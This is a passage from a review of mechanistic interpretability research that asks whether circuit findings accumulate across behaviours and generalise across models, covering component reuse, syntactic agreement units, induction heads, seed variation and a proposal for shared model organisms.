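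Work is sublinear if the total grows more slowly than the number of behaviours studied. With invented numbers, if every behaviour takes 100 hours, ten take 1,000. If the second takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, and so on, ten take about 293. Saving time only once doesn't make the work sublinear. If a team spends 200 hours learning its tools and then 100 hours on each behaviour, its average time per behaviour falls, but the tenth still takes as long as the second.

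Automation makes the test harder to apply because it speeds up finding circuits more than interpreting them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) presents a pipeline that found thousands of circuits without human help, for behaviours that another algorithm had picked out of ordinary text. But people had to label the features to explain how two models make a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause. To keep the labelling manageable, the researchers chose small circuits, with 86 features and error terms in one model and 223 in the other, and both had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Since finding another circuit now takes little work, the test mostly concerns the interpretation.

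Working hours are also hard to compare between teams. Researchers have instead asked whether different behaviours use the same parts of a network, since a part that somebody has already explained shouldn't need explaining again.

### One circuit, two tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) describe the worst case as a model that handles every task in its own way, since the circuits for all its tasks would then be no easier to understand than the model itself. They compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects, in which the prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks what colour the pencil is. GPT-2 Small did too poorly on Colored Objects, so they used GPT-2 Medium, after confirming that its IOI circuit works much like GPT-2 Small's.

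The two tasks use similar steps. Both rely on heads that detect a repeated word ("John" or "pencil") and on mover heads. In IOI, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the wrong name, whereas in Colored Objects a different group of heads steers them towards the colour to copy.

The two circuits share 25 of their 32 distinct heads, or 78%. Four heads belong only to the IOI circuit and three only to the other circuit. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so two random sets of these sizes would share about two heads. The 78% figure depends on a cut-off, however, and Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

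Their next experiment is more convincing than the overlap. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The three inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over right and wrong colours alike. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and a negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7% without any new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised it to 81.5%. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI explanation predicts.

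The researchers used an explanation of one behaviour to predict the result of an experiment on another, and such predictions would make later explanations easier. The experiment isn't a way to improve the model, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong.

Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap. Merullo and colleagues point out that the greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small has essentially no heads or roles in common with the IOI circuit. They chose to compare IOI with Colored Objects because the two tasks seemed to need similar processing, and they compared only attention heads, not MLP blocks. Later studies also found shared circuits for related tasks, such as continuing different kinds of sequence. These results don't show how much of their circuits two unrelated tasks would share.

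A shared answer format can also produce overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that two tasks with "yes" or "no" answers reuse some of the same components, but notes that these components might handle the answer instead of the evidence for it. It concludes from the earlier studies that reuse can happen, but that researchers should not assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

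### Measuring consistency and specificity

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared related and unrelated tasks under one protocol. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard sets of ARC science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task, they found circuits on 1,000 examples and tested them on another 200.

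Every experiment was run with two attribution methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal designed to conserve the total attribution as it passes from layer to layer. The experiments also covered two levels of detail. At the component level, the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and each model has between 234 and 1,188 of them. At the neuron level, the units were individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, at least 229,000 per model, and attention heads were left out.

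Instead of averaging the scores over all prompts, Li and Subramani selected a circuit for every prompt, consisting of the top 10% of units in their main results. They defined the task's circuit as the units that appear in at least half of these. This let them measure four things:

- **Reuse** is the share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over prompts. It measures consistency.
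- **Necessity** is the extra damage from ablating the circuit instead of a random control set of the same size, as a share of the full model's accuracy.
- **The specificity gap** is the drop in accuracy on a task from ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop on the same task from ablating the other tasks' circuits.
- **Jaccard overlap** compares two circuits as before, but counts units instead of edges.

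Suppose, for example, that three addition prompts have the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, C, E}. Only A, B and C appear in at least half of these, so they form the addition circuit. It covers all of the first prompt's circuit and two-thirds of each of the others, so reuse is 7/9, or 78%.

The full model gets 90% of additions right. Without A, B and C it gets 30%, and without three random components it gets 75%. Necessity is therefore (75 − 30) / 90 = 50%. Suppose the IOI circuit is {A, B, F}. The two circuits share two of their four distinct components, an overlap of 0.5. If ablating the IOI circuit lowers accuracy on addition from 90% to 40%, the specificity gap is 60 − 50 = 10 points. The addition circuit is consistent and necessary, but most of the damage from removing it is not specific to addition.

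### Consistent components, specific neurons

Neither level of detail gave circuits that were both consistent and specific:

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Mean specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Mean overlap between tasks | 0.56 | about 0.38 | at most 0.12 | at most 0.12 |

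Reuse among random circuits would be practically zero, because a unit with a 10% chance of entering each prompt's circuit would almost never appear in half of 1,000 circuits. So even the 4% for neurons is a real but small regularity. Stricter definitions of the task's circuit lower all of these figures. When Li and Subramani required a component to appear in every prompt's circuit, mean reuse under EAP-IG was 38.5%. Neuron reuse was already close to zero when they required a neuron to appear in 85% of the prompts' circuits.

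With EAP-IG, ablating another task's component circuit lowered performance on a task almost as much as ablating that task's own circuit. The neuron circuits overlapped very little, except those for the two sets of ARC questions, which come from the same benchmark. The results were similar when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros.

Some failures don't show in the averages. The circuits for Boolean logic had low necessity at both levels, though some of the models were barely better than chance at the task. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged. The choice of units probably explains this, since most of the known computation for IOI happens in attention heads, and the neuron circuits contain none.

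The two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, also produced different circuits for the same task. Their component circuits overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while the circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 under EAP-IG. EAP-IG selected far more MLP blocks in the Gemma models, and RelP drew more of its components from late layers. Comparing an addition circuit from one paper with an IOI circuit from another would therefore reveal more about the papers' methods than about the tasks.

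It isn't clear which method is closer to the truth. Some of the disagreement may come from how Li and Subramani set the methods up: EAP-IG uses blended prompts, while RelP computes its signal only on the corrupted one. Either way, for experiments to be comparable, everybody has to use the same method or run every method on every behaviour.

### General machinery or coarse units?

Li and Subramani mostly treat the low specificity of components as a limitation of circuits, but they also consider the possibility that training produces general-purpose machinery that many behaviours rely on. The shared components would then be a discovery in their own right, and perhaps the most useful one for a programme intended to produce cumulative results.

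They looked for such machinery in Llama-3.2-3B and found that the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, three of which were attention heads. The first head attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which often means that a head is idle. The second sends 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, a larger share than 99.9% of the model's heads. It attends mainly to digits in addition problems, truth values in Boolean logic and names in IOI. The third divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt, and picks out the answer labels in multiple-choice questions.

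The second head does look like a general tool for collecting whatever the question is about, but the evidence is attention patterns on 16 prompts per task. The other 14 shared components are MLP blocks, and Li and Subramani didn't analyse what those do.

I think the size of the units explains a lot of the overlap. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks. A circuit made of 10% of the model's components has 24 components, and under EAP-IG between 20 and 24 of these were MLP blocks on average, depending on the task. Any two sets of 22 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 18, which is an overlap of at least 0.69, whatever the tasks are. In Llama, the addition circuits contained all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. Removing nearly all of a model's MLP blocks will probably make it fail at most tasks, so the specificity gap would be close to zero even if every block did something different for each task.

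This also weakens the control for necessity. Li and Subramani draw the random set from outside the circuit and match its mix of heads and MLP blocks. With 22 of 26 blocks in the circuit, only four are left to draw from, so the match can't be exact.

Smaller circuits were sometimes more specific. With 1% of the components, which is three in Gemma and seven in Llama, the addition circuit was specific in most models. In another test, Li and Subramani compared pairs of circuits, keeping only components that appear for every prompt, and separated the shared components from the rest. Disabling the components found only in the addition circuit removed 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, disabling such components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself. Addition may be the only one of the six tasks with components specific to it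 at this level.

RelP's circuits contain fewer MLP blocks in Gemma, but they don't settle the question because their mean necessity was only 11%. Removing a circuit that is barely necessary can't produce a large specificity gap.

Another result suggests that we can learn little about a task from high component reuse. Li and Subramani followed the small model OLMo-2-1B through its training. Using a threshold of 95%, they found that reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens, at 44–67%, and then declined. During that early stage, the same components recurred across prompts even though the model was still close to chance at addition and the multiple-choice tasks. This is close to a null baseline and suggests that much of the consistency comes from the format of the prompts or the network's general structure.

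The commenter's test illustrates the difference between the two readings. The circuit sizes that Li and Subramani report for Llama-3.2-3B under EAP-IG imply that, on average, about 52% of the components and 5% of the neurons in one task's circuit also appear in another's. If researchers could explain a component once and reuse the explanation, the second task would take roughly half as much work as the first. But each MLP block among these components contains 8,192 neurons and may do something different for the second task. If it does, finding it in both circuits saves no work.

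### Why finer units don't recur

Li and Subramani tested whether features from sparse autoencoders are both consistent and specific in Gemma 2 2B, for which good autoencoders were already available. The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits and just as specific. Mean reuse was 17% for features, 9% for neurons and over 90% for components. Most of the improvement over neurons came from addition.

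Low reuse can mean that the features that select the answer differ from prompt to prompt, as Li and Subramani conclude for IOI. When they removed the 256 features that recurred across IOI prompts, the model still got every answer right. When they removed the top features for each prompt separately, the log-probability of the correct name fell by at least 12, a more than 160,000-fold drop in probability. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template.

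If "Mary" and "Anna" have separate features, the model could use different features for each name while following the same procedure. Reuse counts how often identical units recur, so it can't detect a procedure that runs on different units each time. To find one, researchers would have to group features by role, such as "the name that appears once", and test whether features with the same role have the same effects. This would require them to interpret the features, which the count was meant to avoid.

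### Sixty-seven kinds of grammar

Grammar suits repeated experiments because linguists have long sorted sentences into constructions, and large sets of test sentences for these already exist. In the widest comparison, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ran the same experiment on 67 English grammatical phenomena in seven models. Each phenomenon had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. The researchers used the individual numbers in the vector after each layer as units, and selected the 1% whose size differed most reliably between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

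When Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the pairs for a phenomenon in half and repeated the selection, the two halves agreed on 63–95% of the units, depending on the phenomenon, compared with about 1% when the labels were shuffled. These figures aren't directly comparable to the 4% reuse for neurons, because each of their selections pooled 500 pairs, while Li and Subramani compared the circuits of single prompts. A unit can matter reliably on average without being among the most important for any particular prompt.

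Removing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from less than 1 point in DeepSeek's model to 21 in Gemma, and the most consistent phenomena didn't show the largest effects. So consistency and causal importance have to be measured separately.

The 67 phenomena form 2,211 pairs, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured how many units each pair shares. The overlap ranged from 0.05% to 86%. No unit in any model was selected for all 67 phenomena, which counts against a general grammar module made of such units. The clearest pattern concerned agreement, where the form of one word depends on another:

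| Phenomena compared | Mean share of units in common |
|---|---|
| Two kinds of determiner–noun agreement ("these books") | 69% |
| Two kinds of subject–verb agreement ("the books are") | 40% |
| Two kinds of anaphor agreement ("Mary saw herself") | 23% |
| Agreement phenomena from different categories | 15–23% |
| An agreement phenomenon and a phenomenon of another type | 6–8% |

Some other textbook categories didn't correspond to a shared set of units. Phenomena involving quantifiers, for example, each had consistent units but shared few of them with one another. Only a large set of comparable experiments can show this. Any one of the 67 would be a minor finding, but together they suggest that agreement is a real category for these models and that several others aren't.

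Some of the units shared by different kinds of agreement may respond to surprising sentences in general. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also replaced nouns or verbs with unrelated ones, which made sentences odd but still grammatical. The units that responded to this oddness overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, only slightly less than the lowest overlap between different kinds of agreement, 15%. The researchers didn't test whether removing one phenomenon's units affected the others, so the evidence that agreement phenomena share resources is mostly correlational.

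### Does the mechanism transfer?

A stronger test is to use what researchers found for one phenomenon to control another. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) does this with seven constructions in which an object appears earlier than usual and leaves a gap. For example, "I know who the man liked" is complete, while "I know that the man liked" still needs an object. The paper uses distributed alignment search to learn a single direction in the activations of a Pythia model. Swapping the value along this direction between the two sentences changes whether the model expects an object. The paper then applies the same direction to other constructions, such as "It was the boy that the man liked".

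Directions learned from some constructions also worked on constructions left out of the training. At every position in single-clause sentences, the effect was significantly larger than in two controls. One control was subject–verb agreement. The other used verbs that do or don't take an object, and it addresses the problem of a shared answer format because the model had to choose between the same continuations for a different reason.

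Transfer also depended on details that the usual grammatical description ignores. It was weaker when the training sentences were questions about people ("who") and the test sentences were questions about things ("what"), even within one construction. A direction learned from sentences with one clause worked poorly in the middle of sentences with two. Some constructions were good sources of transfer, while others mainly received it. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models learn robust mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for rare ones. This is plausible, but it rests on seven constructions, two of which needed separate explanations. Relative clauses were the most common but transferred poorly to the others, and topicalization ("Actually, the boy, the man liked") was rare but received little transfer.

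*Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to fifteen languages and four models, covering number agreement, the gender of pronouns and one construction with a gap. A direction learned in one language also controlled the same construction in other languages, more so when the languages had similar grammar. It had significantly less effect on the other two constructions. So these directions recur across sentences and languages but are specific to one phenomenon. In the study by Li and Subramani, neither components nor neurons had both properties.

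Part of the reason is that researchers using alignment search decide in advance which variable to look for. A direction can also be easier to find than to explain, because it shows where the model stores the information but not how the model computes it.

Transfer can also work with a fixed set of neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tests a neuron circuit for subject–verb agreement by copying the circuit's activations between sentences with different structures. For sentences with a prepositional phrase, activations copied from sentences with relative clauses scored 95–97% on a test of sufficiency, compared with 84% for activations from sentences of the same type and 59% for those from simple sentences. Replacing the other neurons in the same layers and positions hardly changed the model's preference for the right verb. A neuron circuit can evidently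 cover several structures, at least for a phenomenon this narrow.

### When overlap and transfer disagree

Counting shared parts and testing transfer can lead to opposite conclusions. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) took the question in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* from neuroscience, where some researchers believe the human brain has a language network separate from the regions for reasoning and knowledge. They found circuits in five models for five tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, and five that need abilities such as reasoning or factual knowledge.

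Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with those for functional tasks, but they also overlapped little with each other, so counting shared parts gave no sign of a language network. But when each circuit was tested on the other tasks, both formal and functional circuits did better on tasks of their own type.

The low overlaps that Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle found seem to conflict with the high ones that Li and Subramani found. Much of the difference probably comes from the units, because Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle looked for important edges, and two circuits can share an MLP block without sharing its connections. An overlap of 0.5 can therefore mean different things in two studies that use the same formula.

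Transfer is closer to what the commenter's test requires because it shows whether a finding about one behaviour also holds for another, but it doesn't prove that the two share an explanation. Rai and colleagues' experiments on mixed prompts showed that one circuit can perform two tasks with two separate mechanisms. A large circuit might pass a transfer test for that reason alone, so transfer scores, like faithfulness scores, need a comparison with random circuits of the same size.

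Researchers could apply the commenter's test to their own programme. Before studying a new behaviour, they would write down which known heads, neurons or directions they expect to find and what each should do, as Merullo and colleagues could do for the mover heads. Afterwards they would record how many of these predictions held, how much of the behaviour the known parts explain, and how many hours they spent on the rest. They should choose the order of the behaviours at random, because if they start with the easy ones, the work will get harder even if their knowledge is accumulating.

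## Comparing results across models

Most of the findings so far describe individual trained networks. The original IOI circuit, for instance, was found in the 124 million trained weights of GPT-2 small. Researchers rarely care about those weights for their own sake. They want to know how transformers in general, or at least a large class of them, handle such sentences.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats generalizing across models as a sampling problem. Psychologists test some people and draw conclusions about people in general, which works if the sample represents the population. Interpretability researchers haven't defined the population of networks they want to draw conclusions about. Trott describes a network by its architecture, its random initial weights (set by a number called the seed) and its training data,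 and a change in any of these might change its circuits. Existing networks also aren't a representative sample of the possible ones, because companies and research groups mostly built them for their own purposes.

Researchers could avoid comparing models by claiming only to describe one network, but then each new model would need a new investigation. Olah and colleagues hoped in 2020 for something like a "periodic table of visual features" that would apply across models. If this universality turned out to be mostly false, they thought the field would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still lists universality among the field's core hypotheses.

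### What counts as the same circuit

Researchers need to define what it means for two networks to share a circuit before asking whether they do. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model attach adjectives to their nouns. If someone retrained the model from a different seed, they would have no reason to expect the same two heads to do this. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The claim about those specific heads therefore can't generalise, and the researchers would have to specify a broader claim that might.

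Neuroscientists have a similar problem, since no two brains are identical, and they compare cells by their gene expression, connections and firing patterns. Trott proposes five comparable ways in which circuits can correspond:

| Correspondence | What has to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the components do | In both networks, removing certain heads stops the model from preferring "Mary" |
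| Developmental | When they form during training | In both networks, the heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Where they are, in absolute or relative terms | The heads are halfway up a 12-layer network and halfway up a 24-layer one |
| Relational | How they connect to other components | In both networks, the heads use the output of heads that look one token back |
| Configurational | The geometry of their weights or activations | In both networks, the heads' weights lie in the same region of weight space |

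Functional correspondence is the minimum, and Trott thinks it is probably the only kind that is strictly necessary. The other kinds add confidence and can reveal what constrains a mechanism. For example, if a head always forms at the same time but in different layers, its timing needs an explanation that its location doesn't. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, likewise argues against treating universality as a single yes-or-no question. It divides the question into parts and finds that their answers differ.

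### Heads that look one token back

Trott tested the developmental and positional kinds on a simple mechanism, attention heads that attend to the previous token. The networks came from Pythia, whose developers released copies trained from different random seeds, along with checkpoints saved during training. Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and examined each network at 16 checkpoints. The text came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each.

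For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is its average attention from each token to the one before:

R(h) = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Here A(i, j) is the share of attention that the head sends from token i to token j. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. If the input has four tokens and the head sends 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 of its attention one step back from the second, third and fourth, its score is 2.1 / 3 = 0.7.

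Trott then took the highest score in each network at each checkpoint and fitted one smooth curve to all these scores, using only the training step as a predictor. The curve explained 95% of the variance. Attention to the previous token began to rise sharply between steps 512 and 2,000, typically near step 1,000, when a Pythia model has read about 2 billion tokens. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two networks of different sizes.

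This agreement is real but easy to overrate. Any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. Pythia also has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so the experiment couldn't detect differences of a few hundred steps in that range. Finally, all the networks learned from the same data. If the data sets the timing, a model trained on other text could differ.

Position was less consistent than timing. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads formed in layer 3 under some seeds and layer 4 under others. Across model sizes, there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers. The findings on position are also less secure, because an alternative score, which divides attention to the previous token by attention to the current one, gave the same pattern for timing but a different one for position. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) likewise found that, in the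 same small model, the ability to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words developed similarly in every seed, while the layer containing the key heads varied.

In larger networks, attention to the previous token appeared slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. Two networks of different sizes also developed more similarly when both were large. Trott didn't remove any heads, so the experiment shows that networks form heads with this attention pattern at similar times, but it doesn't show whether they use them in the same way.

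### Induction heads as the strongest case

Heads that look one token back are also half of the induction circuit, the best-known candidate for a universal circuit. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. At "Dursley", a previous-token head records that the token before it was "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", an induction head attends to the position with that record and makes "Dursley" more likely as the next word.

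According to Trott, induction circuits show four of the five kinds of correspondence. Heads that meet the functional definition appear in models of many sizes. They form at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, and they always work with a previous-token head, although this last match is true by definition. Trott suggests that induction circuits match across models because looking up what followed a token last time obviously helps predict text, and because researchers defined the mechanism in terms of the tokens models process, without first assuming a human concept such as "noun phrase".

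Trott knew of no work on the fifth kind. Later in 2025, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found a fairly simple structure in the weights that implement an induction head. Using a minimal task and a modified transformer, they proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights, and in their experiments three dimensions accounted for how the head emerged. Large models trained on ordinary text may or may not follow the same path. Comparing raw weights can also mislead. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes heads in a two-layer transformer that barely affect the output. Their weights differ from seed to seed because nothing in training makes them converge, so comparing weights exaggerates the difference between networks that behave alike.

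A stronger and much more contested claim is that induction heads are a main cause of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, after reading several pairs of words and their opposites, a model can complete the next pair. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads are a main cause of this ability. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention research, counts six lines of evidence in their work, one of which is that in-context learning improves sharply just when the heads form.

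In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with a rival explanation, function vector heads, in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The output of a function vector head represents the task itself, such as "give the opposite". To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over normal prompts for a task, inserted this average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

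Yin and Steinhardt next removed between 1% and 20% of the heads of each type, replacing their outputs with averages, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the gap grew with model size. But the two types are hard to separate. The top 2% of heads of each type hardly overlapped, yet in most models the top heads of one type ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other. So they repeated the experiment, leaving the top heads of the other type in place each time. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still lowered it a lot.

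Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the conflict between their results and those of Olsson and colleagues to the choice of measure. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. The results also depended on model size. In the smallest model, the two types of head had similar effects on learning from examples, so a team that studied only that model would have missed the difference found in larger ones.

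Later results mostly fit this account. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences, while removing the same number of other heads did little. The task is to learn which tokens follow which, so induction heads ought to matter. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports that function vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples in all three models it tested. Removing induction heads hurt the prediction of ordinary tokens more as the preceding text got longer, and in two models with unusual designs it eventually hurt more than removing function vector heads.

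The division between induction heads and function vector heads may be too sharp. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads are induction heads early in training and change later. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that seem to perform induction over abstract variables instead of particular tokens, and whose outputs can be treated as function vectors.

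Induction heads are good evidence that a mechanism can recur across networks, but their importance depends on the size of the model and on what researchers mean by in-context learning. A catalogue that recorded only whether a model has induction heads would omit these differences in importance.

### Circuits across training and scale

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of whole circuits in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They found circuits for IOI, greater-than, subject–verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she" in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to look for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

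The main components formed after similar amounts of training, regardless of model size. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion, during or just before the improvement on IOI. But individual heads didn't keep the same function. In Pythia-160M, one head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, while the model continued to solve the task.

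Tigges and colleagues therefore tested whether the algorithm had stayed the same when the heads changed. They divided the IOI circuit into three steps: detecting the repeated name, steering attention away from it, and producing the other name. For each step, they measured how much of the relevant effect came from heads with the expected role. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, and they stayed stable over training in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. A network with a different algorithm would have scored low on this test.

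The models also differed in smaller ways. Pythia-160M's circuit had no duplicate token heads, while the circuits of larger models did. Heads that suppress repeated names hurt performance in GPT-2 small but helped in Pythia, where they mostly made the incorrect name less likely. Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task, but each correlation is based on so few model sizes that the lower values are weak evidence. Tigges and colleagues stress that they used simple tasks and a single family of models, and that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

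In *The price of knowing how a network computes* (November 2026), He, Wu and colleagues showed how much networks can vary even when they differ only in their seed. They compared ten training runs of Pythia-160M, all of which solve IOI with 91–99% accuracy. At the last token of each prompt, they replaced the outputs of some heads with those from a prompt in which the other name is repeated. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if this switched the model's answer more than 90% of the time.

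One head was sufficient in two of the runs, four runs needed two heads, and three runs needed three. In the remaining run, no pair was sufficient, and the smallest set that the search found had five heads. In one run, a single head switched the answer on 99.4% of prompts, while the best head in another run switched it on only 23.6%. Success rates also changed within a run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, while the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

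Some of the variation comes from the cut-off, since a head that succeeds 91% of the time counts as sufficient and one that succeeds 89% of the time doesn't, but this can't explain a fall from 93% to 29%. Still, the result is compatible with what Tigges and colleagues found, because a network can follow the same three steps whether one head moves the name or several do. Makou and colleagues likewise concluded that circuits with different structures needn't be different mechanisms. The size of the circuit, which many studies report as a main result, doesn't generalise. He and colleagues also found that GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models of the same architecture, trained from different seeds using another recipe, needed two each. Testing only those five would have made the number seem stable.

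In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads across training runs without choosing a task. They trained more than 1,200 small networks in 26 configurations, using 50 seeds for most configurations and five for the two largest. For each head in one network, they found the head in the same layer of a retrained copy whose attention pattern was most similar across 100 prompts. In an eight-layer network, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were the least stable in most configurations, and the drop in stability was larger in deeper networks.

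Attention is never negative, so even unrelated patterns have a similarity above zero, and picking the best match raises the score further. A similarity of 0.70 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the heads recur. Bali and colleagues also report that the vectors the heads add to are more stable than the heads, but they measured the vectors differently, so the two figures aren't on the same scale. Their most useful finding for designing experiments is that the training recipe affects how stable the heads are. With AdamW, an optimiser that handles weight decay separately, the heads of deeper networks were clearly more stable across seeds, and performance hardly changed.

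Architecture may matter even more. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models, in which every attention head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped query attention, where groups of heads share them. Removing two to six heads cut the Qwen models' performance on repeated sequences by 80%, while the same drop required removing 22 and 28 heads from the two larger Pythia models. On IOI, an 80% drop required removing one head from each Qwen model and two to five from the Pythia models.

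Venkatesh concludes that architecture is a better predictor than size of how concentrated a circuit is, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in their data and training. The units differ too, since removing one set of shared keys and values in these Qwen models affects six or seven heads at once. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both IOI and factual recall was in the first layer, where damage could disrupt almost anything the model does. Venkatesh used a random head from a middle layer as a control, but another head from the first layer would have been a better one.

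How far a finding should travel presumably depends on what two models have in common. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) offers a rough guide. It compares how models distribute their attention over the tokens of the same 850 documents, after removing the effect of position:

| Models compared | Pairs | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A base model and its instruction-tuned version | 12 | 0.97 |
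| Same family and data, different sizes | 22 | 0.89 |
| Pythia models of the same size, different seeds | 225 | 0.82 |
| Same architecture, different developers | 28 | 0.79 |
| Different developers, data and tokenizers | 85 | 0.76 |

The seed figure isn't directly comparable because those pairs were scored on longer stretches of text. The range is still narrow, and even models with hardly anything in common agree at 0.76, probably because much of the attention pattern comes from the text. Agreement on where attention goes doesn't establish that the models use the same circuits.

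A more direct test is to predict one model's circuit from another's. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) learns to predict a larger model's circuit from the importance scores of a small model's components. Across two model families and six tasks, the predicted circuits were often faithful, and sometimes more faithful than circuits found by scoring the larger model's components directly. The predictions were worse for harder pairs of models.

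### Should the field agree on model organisms?

Geneticists learned a great deal from fruit flies partly because many laboratories studied the same species. Interpretability researchers could likewise agree to study a few networks, as many already do informally with GPT-2 small.

The term "model organism" now also commonly means a network that researchers deliberately train to show some behaviour so that they can test whether their methods detect it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that such a network should show the behaviour reliably, stay about as capable as the original, and give no obvious sign of the training in its text or activations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that what interpretability methods find in these networks depends strongly on how researchers trained them. The same concern applies to networks that researchers agree to study in common,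 given how much the optimiser affected the results of Bali and colleagues.

The experiments above suggest what an agreed network should offer:

- **Open weights, training data and checkpoints.** Neither Trott nor Tigges and colleagues could have studied timing without checkpoints.
- **Retrained copies.** With only one of the ten Pythia-160M runs, He and colleagues might have concluded that IOI needs a single head, or five.
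- **Several sizes.** The relative importance of induction heads and function vector heads changes with scale.
- **Enough ability.** Pythia-70M doesn't learn IOI, and GPT-2 small fails most of the tasks in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.
- **Low cost.** Trott ran the whole experiment on a 2022 laptop.
- **Resemblance to the models people care about.**

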